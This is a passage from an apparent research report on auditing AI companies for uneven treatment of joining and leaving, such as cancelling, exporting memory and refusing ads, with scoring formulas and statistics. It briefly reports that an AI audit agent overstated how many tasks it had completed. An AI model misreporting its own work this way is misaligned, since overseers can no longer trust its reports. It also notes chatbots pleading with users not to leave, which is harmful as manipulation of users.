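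People also remember the tobacco industry because its files were so damning. If a company in another industry sincerely appealed to freedom of choice, nobody would have had much reason to sue for its memos or write about it. So the tobacco case shows that an appeal to choice can be a pretext for decades, but we can't use it to estimate how often such appeals are pretexts, which we would need to know to set the starting odds.

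## How can the evidence be collected?

Anyone can test how an AI company treats its users by opening an account, asking for their data and trying to cancel. This takes no lawsuit, whereas outsiders could read the tobacco companies' memos only after years of litigation. But the results will persuade skeptics only if another researcher could repeat the tests and the testers could not pick examples that suited them.

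### A precedent from gambling

In March and April 2022, researchers opened accounts on ten popular British gambling sites, placed bets, withdrew their money and tried to close the accounts. Their report, the Behavioural Insights Team's *Behavioural Risk Audit of Gambling Operator Platforms* (2022), covers both tasks that earn a site money and tasks that cost it money.

| Profitable task | Unprofitable task | What the researchers found |
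|---|---|---|
| Depositing money | Withdrawing it | At least four sites had a quick-deposit button set above the minimum deposit; eight required a minimum balance before a withdrawal |
| Placing a bet | Setting a limit on deposits | 4.5 steps to bet and 7.5 to set a limit, on average |
| Opening an account | Closing it | Opening took a short form; on six sites, closing meant contacting customer support |

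Some friction on withdrawals may come from fraud checks, and researchers can't tell this from counting steps. But the audit took only four researchers and five weeks, according to the Behavioural Insights Team, which has encouraged researchers in other industries to run similar audits.

The team took several precautions that would suit a study of AI companies. Before the main audit, each researcher tested the same site alone, and then the team compared notes and revised its recording form. The researchers wrote a glossary so that everyone used the same names for the same design features, captured their screens, and checked one another's records afterward. They still lost some data. They dropped one popular site, bet365, because its security controls conflicted with their network. Although the study found unsubscribing difficult on seven of the ten sites, the team accidentally unsubscribed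 from another site's emails and missed most of them.

### Fixing the plan in advance

Researchers studying AI companies should publish a dated plan before running any test. It should name the companies, subscription plans, regions and testing dates, the places where the researchers will look for statements, and the tasks they will compare.

Without a plan, a critic could make almost any company look bad by testing several pairs of choices and reporting only the worst. Suppose a sincere company treats any given pair unevenly 40% of the time, as in the invented example in the previous section. If the pairs are independent, a critic who tests four has a 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%, chance of finding at least one uneven pair. A defender could also cheat by reporting only the best pair. If a company using a pretext treats each pair evenly 10% of the time, a defender who tests four has a 34% chance of finding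 at least one even pair.

Published rankings are the simplest way to choose companies, and both the gambling researchers and Kochar and colleagues used them. Companion apps are harder to sample because there are so many small ones. For *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) searched Apple's App Store for ten phrases such as "chatbot" and "AI assistant." They applied written rules, such as a minimum of 50 reviews, which cut 568 listings to 344 apps. They examined the 34 most popular apps and then random batches of the rest. The first batch yielded one new type of privacy or security control and the next two none, so they stopped at 87 apps.

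That method works well for finding what kinds of control exist. It can't show which companies treat users evenly, because the researchers stopped once they found no new controls, whether or not they had enough evidence about each app. They also left out controls that only paying users get, so a study of subscriptions would need a different rule for which controls to include.

The plan should also specify what researchers will do when they can't test a product. Jarin and colleagues left Grok out of their memory audit because its bot detection blocked their software, and they lost Meta AI and Perplexity when both dropped long-term memory during the study. Researchers should list such products as untested and give the reason. If they replaced them without saying so, a company could avoid scrutiny by making its product hard to test.

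### Collecting and coding statements

The researchers also need a rule for finding what companies have said about user control. They might gather every company announcement, every help page about a tested control, and every interview or public post by the chief executive over the past two years, then search for words such as "choice," "control" and "adults." They should keep every relevant match, including statements that support unprofitable choices. If they collected only Altman's posts about erotica, they would miss OpenAI's promise that users can turn off ad personalization. Privacy pages alone would overrepresent such promises, because their purpose is to describe controls.

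Two people should then code each statement independently, without knowing how the company did in the practical tests. They decide whether the statement cites user choice as a reason for a feature or policy, and which choices that reason covers. They need a written rule with examples, because one coder might read Meta's heading "You're in Control" as a defense of the advertising policy and the other as a label for some settings.

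*Cohen's kappa* measures how far two coders agree beyond what chance would produce:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of statements on which the two coders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two coders sort 100 statements as follows.

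| | B: appeal to user choice | B: not an appeal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: appeal to user choice | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| A: not an appeal | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 85 statements. By chance, both would say "appeal" 0.75 × 0.60 = 45% of the time and both would say "not an appeal" 0.25 × 0.40 = 10% of the time, so the expected agreement is 55%. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55), or 0.67, which means the coders achieved two thirds of the possible agreement beyond chance. The table shows that Coder A counted all 15 disputed statements as appeals, so A reads the definition more broadly than B, and a clearer rule might settle most of them.

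The same 85% agreement could be little better than chance if appeals were rare. If each coder labeled only 10% of statements as appeals, the coders would agree on 82% of statements by chance, and kappa would be 0.17.

When coders disagree, they should discuss why, revise the rule and try it on statements they haven't seen. The coders who looked for dark patterns on websites in Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand's *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026) did this, and their agreement (kappa) rose from 0.52 on the first 20 sites to 0.74 on the next 20. The two people who checked answers in Jarin and colleagues' study reached 0.93, but they only had to judge whether an assistant had revealed a known fact. Deciding whether an executive has appealed to user choice is more like the dark-pattern task.

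Kwesi and colleagues didn't calculate kappa. Their two coders met regularly and settled differences by discussion, which is reasonable for listing controls. But if the coding is used to accuse companies of double standards, readers should be able to see how often the coders disagreed before they talked.

### Pairing the tasks

Each pair of tasks should involve the same product and, where possible, the same account. Researchers can use the four-step rule given earlier to decide which task is profitable. They should define where each task ends, since a company may call an export finished when it has only accepted the request.

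| Pair | The profitable task ends when | The unprofitable task ends when | What to check later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribe and cancel | The paid plan is active | The account shows that the plan won't renew | The card statement after the next billing date |
| Import and export | The new service can use the imported data | A readable file is on the tester's computer | Whether the file contains every chat and memory on the tester's list |
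| Turn memory on and erase it | The assistant recalls a fact in a new chat | The service confirms the deletion | Whether the fact comes back |
| Start and end a conversation | The first reply arrives | The tester has said goodbye and closed the chat | Messages and notifications over the next week |

Researchers should test all four pairs for every company and record "not offered" where an option is missing. Where memory is on by default, they should record zero steps for turning it on. They can also turn it off and back on to compare the two processes.

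### Running the tests

Testers can follow the same routine for every task:

1. Open a fresh account in a clean browser profile or on a reset phone. Note the date, region, plan and app version.
2. Start recording the screen, and begin the task from the home page.
3. Count every click, tap and compulsory answer.
4. Time the active work and the waiting separately.
5. Copy the wording of each screen, and note which option is preselected or most prominent.
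6. Record the outcome, even if the tester gave up.

Sheil and colleagues followed a similar protocol for newspaper subscriptions and also recorded designs that helped the customer, which a form only for complaints would have had no place for. For example, *The Washington Post* made its "Continue to cancel" button more prominent than the button for staying.

A tester who already knows how to do a task will make it look easier than it is. On some gambling sites, searching for "cancellation" brought up nothing relevant, while "closure" found the right page. A tester who already knew to search for "closure" would have recorded one quick search. At least one tester for each product should be new to it, and the count should include wrong turns.

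Testers' location and payment method can also prevent them from subscribing. Sheil and colleagues attempted 80 subscriptions and failed to complete 13, some because a site rejected their virtual card or required a real local address. The *Los Angeles Times* rejected all five of their invented customers, possibly because it detected that they were disguising their location. Testers who live in the region and pay with a local card would avoid most of these problems. They should also keep separate records of subscriptions bought through a phone's app store.

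Testing ten companies on web and mobile, in three regions, and on free and paid plans would require 120 accounts and up to 960 tasks. Sheil and colleagues needed about two person-months to carry out and code 134 tasks (67 subscriptions and 67 cancellations). At that rate, 960 tasks would take one person more than 14 months.

A smaller design would keep the most useful comparisons. Researchers could test subscribing and canceling in all three regions, whose laws differ. They could test the other three pairs in one region, on both free and paid plans. This would take 360 tasks, or a little over five person-months. Sixty subscriptions at $20 each would cost $1,200. Conversations would need extra repetitions, as in De Freitas's audit of goodbyes.

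### Checking that the choice took effect

A confirmation message shows only what a company has promised, so testers have to check later whether it kept the promise. For subscriptions, they should check the card statement after the next billing date. They should also keep the email address active for later messages. *The Daily Wire* sent Sheil and colleagues an offer to return nineteen days after they canceled, followed by two reminders. Testers should also revisit closed accounts, because seven of the ten gambling sites either never fully closed the account or made it very easy to reopen.

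For memory, testers can repeat the deletion audit described earlier, adding a second check after 30 days and a comparison account that never received the facts.

### Language models as testers

Sun and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could take over some of this work. They studied data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, because California's privacy law lets people ask what such companies hold about them. They took 456 brokers' websites from a state register. A person in California followed the request process on 100 of them, stopping just before submitting, and human coders marked the dark patterns. An agent built on GPT-5, a model from 2025, was then run on the same sites.

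The agent's accuracy depended heavily on its instructions. Given only definitions of eight dark patterns, it correctly judged whether a pattern was present 70.8% of the time. Telling it to act as an auditor made it report more patterns, many of them wrongly, and accuracy fell to 63.6%. With worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose to 86.7%. Under these instructions, 88% of the patterns it reported were correct, but it found only 74% of those the human coders had found. Many of the examples were based on the same 100 sites used to test the agent, so these figures may slightly overstate its accuracy.

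It did best on problems visible on a single screen. It was 96.6% accurate on unnecessary steps, which is encouraging for counting clicks. But it found only 40.5% of the cases of hidden information, such as instructions inside a section that the user has to expand. When it reported a "privacy maze," in which the user has to piece together a process from several pages, it was wrong more than a third of the time.

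The agent also overstated how often it finished. On the 100 sites, its software reported completing 95% of the tasks, but the researchers' checks found that it had completed 87%. On the other 356 sites, it reported 89% and the checks found 79%. Crashes, other technical faults and security barriers such as CAPTCHAs (puzzles that block bots) caused about half of all failures. In another quarter, the agent reached a form but didn't fully explore it. Newer models would probably handle the forms better but would still run into the security barriers.

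These failures could bias a comparison between joining and leaving. Sun and colleagues left unfinished runs out of their accuracy figures, including runs where the agent couldn't find the request page, although they recognized that a dark pattern may make a page hard to find. If agents fail most often on complicated exits, dropping those runs would make leaving look easier than it is. A person should therefore repeat every failed run.

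An agent costs about 52 cents a site, which is cheap enough to search many sites for likely problems, and the researchers recommend using it that way. People should still make the final judgment, especially when the agent runs on a model made by one of the companies being tested. An agent that stops before submitting a request also can't show whether the company would honor it.

### Changing screens and products

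Companies often run A/B tests, in which different users see different versions of a screen. Suppose a company shows a harder cancellation page to a share *q* of its users, chosen at random. The chance that *n* fresh accounts include at least one that sees it is:

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If the company shows the page to 20% of users, researchers using three accounts have only a 49% chance of seeing it. Raising the chance above 95% would take 14 accounts. Few studies could use that many for every task, so researchers should say how many accounts they used and describe their results as what those accounts were shown.

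New accounts may also miss screens that a company shows only to long-standing customers, such as a discount for people about to leave. Volunteers could record their screens when they cancel for their own reasons. The Behavioural Insights Team recommended adding observations of ordinary users to audits like its own.

Products can also change during a study. Testers should do both tasks in a pair as close together as possible, so that a redesign is less likely to affect only one. They should then repeat the whole set a few months later to see whether a company improved after criticism or made leaving harder once it had more to lose. The gambling researchers returned to the subject two years later in the Behavioural Insights Team's *Behavioural Audit of Gambling Management Tools* (2024), which again followed users from sign-up to setting limits.

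### Rules against automated testing

Online services commonly restrict automated access in their terms of use, and some also forbid accounts under false names. These rules serve legitimate purposes, such as stopping spam, but they also make independent testing harder. Researchers should save each company's terms on the day they start and get legal and ethical advice. Where a test would break the rules, they should ask the company for permission and publish its answer. Asking alerts the company, so it makes sense to finish the permitted manual tests first.

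Researchers have handled CAPTCHAs in different ways. Jarin and colleagues logged in and solved them by hand, then let their software run the conversations. Sun and colleagues didn't try to get around CAPTCHAs or disguise their agent, so they accepted that they would miss some sites. People could do most of the work for the 360 tasks above by hand, which would avoid the problem.

Testers should also note where security checks appear. A CAPTCHA at sign-up helps stop spammers from creating accounts in bulk, but a company has a less obvious reason to require one when a paying customer cancels.

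### Archiving and corrections

Companies rewrite their statements, help pages and screens, so researchers should save dated copies of all those they rely on and publish the full set after removing personal details. Sheil and colleagues released their cancellation videos, which lets others recount the clicks. The gambling report's team acknowledged including only the screenshots that showed its findings most clearly, so readers can't use them to judge how typical a design was.

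Each company should have a chance to correct mistakes in the findings before publication, since a tester may have overlooked a button that the company could point out. Ranking Digital Rights, an initiative that assesses technology companies' policies, has a second reviewer check each assessment and settles any differences before it invites the company to comment. Its researchers then decide whether the comments justify a change.

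A company that requests a correction should provide evidence of what users could see on the test date. If it fixes the problem after hearing from the researchers, they should report the new design with its own date and keep the original result.

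## How can asymmetry be scored?

The tests will produce click counts, waiting times, screenshots and card statements for every pair of choices. To compare companies, or one company before and after a redesign, researchers need to reduce these records to a few numbers without hiding what matters. Some measures of friction already exist, most designed for shopping sites, subscriptions and government forms.

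### Existing measures of friction

The simplest measure is a ratio of clicks. Mills, Whittle and colleagues (2023), in *Dark patterns and sludge audits*, opened and deleted accounts on 14 large online services, then divided the clicks needed to join by the clicks needed to leave. A ratio below 1 means leaving takes more clicks than joining. Spotify scored 0.21, with 4 clicks to join and 19 to leave. LinkedIn scored 2.14, with 15 clicks to join and 7 to leave, because it makes new users enter details about their work.

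The ratio depends partly on who does the clicking. When a second researcher repeated the audit about seven months later, deleting a Facebook account took 24 clicks instead of 9, and deleting a Spotify account took 9 instead of 19. Both researchers got lost on some sites and had to search the web or experiment to work out how to leave. Those wrong turns should count because they are part of what makes leaving hard, but one person's total is not a reliable figure for a service.

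A ratio close to 1 can also hide pressure, because a click count doesn't reflect what is on each screen. Amazon Prime took 4 clicks to join and 6 to leave, but the cancellation pages played on members' fear of losing something and gave them many chances to turn back. Sheil and colleagues counted four clicks to cancel *The Daily Wire*, only one more than to subscribe, but the site also made customers answer three survey questions and type "CONFIRM." A customer trying to cancel the *Financial Times* came to a button labeled "Confirm change" that would have bought an annual plan.

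Timing a cancellation captures some of the difficulty that counting clicks misses. When Sheil and colleagues phoned the Dutch newspaper *NRC* to cancel, they spent ten minutes on hold. Researchers can also measure delay by how much a company charges after the customer first tries to cancel. New York City's cancellation rule requires companies that break it to repay that amount.

A *sludge audit* combines several of these measures. Sunstein's *Sludge Audits* (2020) uses "sludge" to mean excessive or unjustified friction and urges companies and public bodies to check for it regularly. *Making government easier by eliminating ‘sludge’*, from the Behavioural Insights Unit in New South Wales, Australia, describes an audit that estimates the time and money a process takes and rates each step against written criteria. The OECD's *Fixing frictions* reports that 16 governments have tried such audits.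 It lists four psychological burdens: searching for information, choosing between unclear options, the mental effort of meeting requirements, and emotional strain. A chatbot's plea not to leave would fall under the last. But a sludge audit normally examines one process at a time, so it can show that a company's export tool is slow without showing whether its import tool is any faster.

Legal checklists compare the two choices. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Avoiding Dark Patterns* (2024) turns the state's symmetry rule into questions that businesses can ask about their own designs. The agency judges a design by its effect, not its intent, which suits outside testers because they can observe only the effect. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Click to Cancel Rule* (2026) requires companies to make canceling as easy as signing up and to offer it through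 the same medium. Neither text sets a number of steps or explains how to weigh a ten-minute wait against an extra screen. New York City also lets companies offer a departing customer a discount if the offer doesn't obstruct or unreasonably delay the cancellation, so someone has to judge each offer.

Some measures of asymmetry cover only the options that exist. In *Dark Patterns at Scale*, Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019) call a design asymmetric if it places unequal burdens on the choices available in the interface, and they put designs that remove choices in a separate category. Their software searched the text of about 11,000 shopping sites and found 1,818 dark patterns, a minimum because it couldn't detect tricks of color or layout. Under their definition, burying an ad setting six screens deep is asymmetric, but leaving it out isn't. A score for AI companies has to count leaving it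 out as worse.

### Leaving must not cost more than joining

Designers can also treat symmetry as a requirement to meet before a product is released. In a September 2026 paper on financial apps, Awakan, Aroonwechkul and colleagues (2026), in *Redesigning Trust*, require that leaving a service never cost the user more effort than joining it. They measure effort as:

cost = *w*₁ × steps + *w*₂ × inputs + *w*₃ × prompts

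A step is a move from one screen to the next, an input is a compulsory field, and a prompt is an interruption such as a warning or an offer to stay. The weights reflect how much effort each takes. Awakan and colleagues illustrate the formula with invented counts and weights of 1, 1.5 and 2.

| Process | Steps | Inputs | Prompts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing up | 3 | 4 | 1 | 11 |
| Canceling | 6 | 0 | 3 | 12 |
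| Canceling after a redesign | 3 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

Canceling looks only slightly harder than signing up, but that result depends on the weights, and no study has established the right ones. If an input counted for 2 instead of 1.5, signing up would score 13 and canceling would still score 12, so a company could say that canceling was easier.

Awakan and colleagues prove that a designer doesn't need the weights. The total for leaving is no higher than the total for joining under every possible set of weights if and only if leaving takes no more steps, inputs or prompts. If leaving is no worse on any of these three counts, no weighting can make its total higher. If it is worse on even one, putting all the weight on that count makes the total for leaving higher. The original cancellation process therefore fails this test, and the redesigned one passes whatever the weights.

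This removes the argument about weights but not the one about counting. Awakan and colleagues repeat Sheil and colleagues' warning that click counts may not capture the difficulty people experience. Awakan and colleagues call their own test a minimum, since a company could pass it and still manipulate people through wording or timing, or by making both joining and leaving tedious. One of them checked their model credit card app by going through both processes, but they didn't test it on users.

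The requirement also gives only a pass or a fail. A company that adds one screen to its cancellation process fails, and so does a company that makes customers phone during office hours. Comparing the two requires a graded score.

### An illustrative score

The following score is an original illustration, not an established measure, and nobody has checked it against users' experience. It rates how well a company honors a choice, from 0 to 1:

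*H* = *A* × (*E* + *C* + *P* + *N*) / 4

- *A*, availability, is 1 if the option exists and 0 if it doesn't.
- *E*, ease, is the number of steps the profitable choice takes divided by the number this choice takes, with a maximum of 1.
- *C*, completeness, is the share of the choice that the company carries out.
- *P*, freedom from penalty, is 1 if the user loses nothing unrelated to the choice, 0.5 for a minor loss and 0 for a serious one.
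- *N*, freedom from pressure, is 1 if nothing pushes the user to reconsider, 0.5 for a single attempt and 0 for repeated ones.

The asymmetry of a pair, *D*, is *H* for the profitable choice minus *H* for the unprofitable one. *D* is 0 when the company honors both equally and 1 when it honors the profitable choice fully and the other not at all. *P* and *N* are judgments, so two people should score them separately, as they do when coding statements.

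In a hypothetical companion app, every choice that makes the company money scores 1. Subscribing takes two steps and canceling takes five, one of which shows a message saying the user's companion will be heartbroken. Importing a memory takes three steps, while exporting it takes six and returns only 60% of the entries. Users can't refuse personalized ads.

| Unprofitable choice | *A* | *E* | *C* | *P* | *N* | *H* | *D* |
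|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canceling | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.725 | 0.275 |
| Exporting memory | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.775 | 0.225 |
| Refusing personalized ads | 0 | – | – | – | – | 0 | 1 |

The mean asymmetry is 0.50, and two thirds of it comes from the missing ad setting. Another app could also average 0.50 by half-honoring all three choices, and it would need quite different repairs, so the mean should never appear without the rows used to calculate it.

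### How the formula changes the result

Averaging the four components assumes that a strength in one makes up for a weakness in another, while multiplying them assumes that each failure makes the others worse. For canceling, the product is 0.4 × 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.2, so *D* is 0.8, compared with 0.275 under averaging. A third method multiplies completeness by the average of the other three components.

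| Asymmetry (*D*) | Averaging | Multiplying | Completeness × average of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canceling | 0.275 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| Exporting memory | 0.225 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Refusing personalized ads | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.62 |

Every column describes the same app, yet a critic could correctly calculate a score of 0.83 and the company 0.50. The ranking also changes, with canceling worse than exporting by the first two methods and better by the third. Only the missing ad setting gets the same score by every method.

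Averaging is seriously flawed because it gives a high score to a button that does nothing. In the memory audit by Jarin and colleagues, deleting Copilot's memory made it only about 4% less likely to reveal a user's facts when asked directly. If the delete button were otherwise perfect, averaging would give it 0.76. Multiplying would give it 0.04, which is much closer to how a user who wanted to be forgotten would rate it.

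Multiplying, however, magnifies measurement errors. Different testers' counts of 9 and 24 clicks for Facebook give *E* values of 0.56 and 0.21. If every other component is 1, averaging produces scores of 0.89 and 0.80, so the choice of tester hardly matters, but multiplying leaves the scores at 0.56 and 0.21. The third method is a reasonable compromise, because a choice that the company doesn't carry out is worth little however pleasant the screens are, while steps and messages can plausibly offset each other.

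Weighting the components equally is also a choice. When each component counts for a quarter, one guilt message worsens a company's score by 0.125, as much as doubling the number of steps does. Nobody has shown that users find the two equally discouraging. Researchers could test this by showing people cancellation screens with different numbers of steps and guilt messages and recording how many give up on cancelling.

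Until then, the reasoning of Awakan and colleagues offers a safe rule. If one company scores at least as high as another on every component, its overall score will be at least as high under any weights and all three methods. If each is better on some component, their order may depend on the formula. An app that scores 1 on three components and 0.2 on the fourth ranks above one that scores 0.75 on all four if the scores are averaged (0.80 to 0.75), but below it if they are multiplied (0.20 to 0.32). The OECD warns that people often misread composite indexes because they can't see how the publisher built them. Researchers should publish every component, give results under more than one formula, and avoid ranking companies whose order changes with the formula.

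### Plotting words against conduct

*H* and *D* measure only how a company treats users. Whether it has a double standard also depends on what it has said, so each pair gets a separate score, *S*, for the company's statements. *S* is 1 if the company has appealed to user choice in terms that clearly cover the unprofitable choice, 0.5 if the coverage is arguable, and 0 if it has made no such appeal.

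Suppose the invented app has told users that their memories are theirs to take anywhere. Its chief executive has defended AI companions by saying that adults know what is good for them, which arguably covers advertising too. The company has never said anything that bears on canceling. On a chart with *S* along the bottom and *D* up the side, its three pairs would fall here:

| Pair | *S* | *D* | Position on the chart |
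|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribing and canceling | 0 | 0.275 | Low on the left: somewhat poor service, but no principle to betray |
| Importing and exporting memory | 1 | 0.225 | Low on the right: a clear promise, mostly kept |
| Accepting and refusing personalized ads | 0.5 | 1 | High in the middle: total refusal, with room to argue about what the company claimed |

The charge of a double standard is strongest in the top right corner of the chart, where a company has plainly said that users should decide and then doesn't let them. None of the three pairs is there. The company averages 0.5 on both scores, which would put it in the center of the chart, a position that describes none of its choices. Researchers should therefore plot pairs rather than averages, with a different color for each company.

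Multiplying *S* by *D* to get a hypocrisy score would let a company improve its score by deleting its promises. On the chart, deleting promises moves a company's points to the left but no lower, so readers can see that users are no better off.

### How many pairs are enough?

All three of the invented app's pairs favor the profitable choice. The *sign test* estimates how easily that could happen by chance. It ignores the size of each difference and counts only its direction, leaving out ties. If each pair were equally likely to go either way, the probability that all *n* pairs would point in the same direction is:

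*p* = 2 × (1/2)ⁿ

The 2 makes the test two-sided, because pairs that all favored the unprofitable choice would be just as surprising. A small *p* means chance alone would rarely produce such a lopsided result.

| Pairs that aren't tied | Pairs favoring the profitable choice | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.125 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.070 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.008 |

Three out of three is weak evidence, since three results would all go the same way by chance one time in four. Eight results would all go the same way by chance less than one time in a hundred, but a single exception raises *p* above 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

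Some real audits meet that threshold and others don't. In the first audit by Mills and colleagues, eight services took more clicks to leave than to join, five took fewer, and TikTok was tied. The researchers conclude that popular services are easier to join than to leave, but a sign test on the 13 untied services gives a *p* of 0.58, so chance could easily explain the split. They had also chosen services with a reputation for dark patterns, which should have made a lopsided result more likely.

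The result is clearer for the newspapers. Of the nine American sites that the Texan in Sheil and colleagues' study joined, seven took more clicks to cancel than to join, *The Wall Street Journal* required a phone call to cancel, and *Barron's* took the same number of clicks for both. Excluding that tie, cancelling was harder than joining at all eight sites (*p* = 0.008).

The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent, but these aren't entirely independent. *The New York Times* owns *The Athletic*, so the same managers may have approved both cancellation processes. Counting the two as one gives seven out of seven and a *p* of 0.016, which is still strong evidence. The problem is worse within one AI company if the same team runs several of the tools.

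A study with four pairs per company can't reach the usual significance threshold for any single company, because even four out of four gives a *p* of 0.125. It could reach the threshold for the industry as a whole. If researchers took one overall direction from each of ten companies and nine favored the profitable choices, *p* would be 0.021, which would be evidence of a general tendency but not proof against any particular company.

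The test also counts a *D* of 0.01 the same as a *D* of 1. Researchers should decide beforehand how small a difference counts as a tie, based on how much their own testers disagree. A low *p* rules out chance but not the innocent explanations discussed earlier.

### Options the law requires

About 30 American states have their own versions of the federal rule that the court struck down, according to Skadden's *New York City’s Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses. An AI company should get full credit in *H* for an easy cancellation process that the law requires, because the user can leave just as easily as if the company had offered it voluntarily. But researchers should mark legally required options and publish a second mean without them, since compliance is weak evidence of sincerity.

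For the invented app, leaving out canceling raises the mean from 0.50 to 0.61. Leaving out a pair that the law covers could lower the mean for a company if that was its only uneven pair. Comparisons between regions should cover every component. Canceling *Barron's* took five clicks in both Texas and California, so a comparison of *E* alone would have shown no difference, but *Barron's* offered discounts only to the Texan.

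### Missing results and negative scores

*A* should be 0 only when researchers have confirmed that the company doesn't offer the option. If they couldn't test an option, they should give a range. For example, if the invented app's export had gone untested, *D* for that pair could be anything from 0 to 1, because importing scored 1. The app's mean would then lie between 0.43 and 0.76. Dropping the pair would give a single figure of 0.64, which looks more precise but assumes that the pair's *D* equals the average of the other two. Testers who can't yet tell whether a cancellation stopped the charges can likewise give a range for *H* by calculating it with *C* at 0 and at 1.

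*D* is negative when a company honors the unprofitable choice better. ChatGPT users can export their chats but have no tool for importing chats from a competitor. If the export scored 0.9, *D* for that pair would be −0.9. Testers would need a fixed number of steps as the benchmark for *E*, since there are no import steps to count. Researchers should keep negative scores, because rounding them up to zero would make every company look either neutral or biased toward profit.

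The formula has this kind of bias. Because *E* can't exceed 1 and the profitable choice is measured against itself, having fewer steps to leave than to join doesn't improve the score. LinkedIn, which takes 15 clicks to join and 7 to leave, would score the same as a service that takes 7 for each. Testers could correct this by setting *E* for joining at 7/15, or 0.47, which would give LinkedIn a *D* of −0.13 if everything else were equal.

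Positive and negative scores can also cancel out. A company with one pair at 0.9 and another at −0.9 has a mean of 0, although it treats both pairs very unevenly. Such a company looks more disorganized than greedy. The mean shows whether a company leans toward profit, while the average size of the differences, ignoring their signs, shows how uneven it is overall.

### Gaming the score

A public score gives companies a reason to improve, and users benefit from a shorter cancellation process whatever the company's motive. But a company may find it cheaper to improve its score than its product.

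One way to lower the score is to make joining harder. Sheil and colleagues warn that long sign-up processes could help companies get around laws that require canceling to be as easy as subscribing. If the invented app added three screens to its sign-up, both processes would take five steps and *D* for canceling would fall from 0.275 to 0.125, with no benefit to users. Lost sign-ups would deter most companies from adding many steps, though some, like LinkedIn, accept a long sign-up for other reasons.

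Awakan and colleagues close this loophole with a fixed limit on the steps and prompts involved in leaving, however long joining takes. Mills and colleagues suggest a similar cap. When calculating the score, testers could count at most three steps for the profitable choice, so the padded sign-up would lower *D* only to 0.225.

Companies can also hide effort from testers' counts by merging four screens into one long form or putting a short cancellation process behind a hard-to-find link. Awakan and colleagues start counting at the home screen, so their count includes the search for the link. They count a dialog as a single prompt only if it offers one yes-or-no decision in a limited number of words, and they count any demand for a document or a phone call separately. But they count a wait as one more step, so a seven-day wait for an export would add only as much to the score as one extra screen.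 Testers should therefore report waiting time in hours or days next to the score.

The easiest way to game the score is to add a token option. Suppose the invented app introduced an ad setting that was easy to find, free and politely worded but stopped only 10% of the personalization. If *H* were an average, it would rise from 0 to 0.775, and the app's mean asymmetry would fall from 0.50 to 0.24. With completeness as a multiplier, *H* would be only 0.1. This is the strongest reason to use completeness as a multiplier in any score that companies know about.

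Finally, a company can improve only the choices being tested. Researchers could publish a long list of possible pairs in their plan and randomly select some shortly before testing, so that companies wouldn't know which choices to improve.
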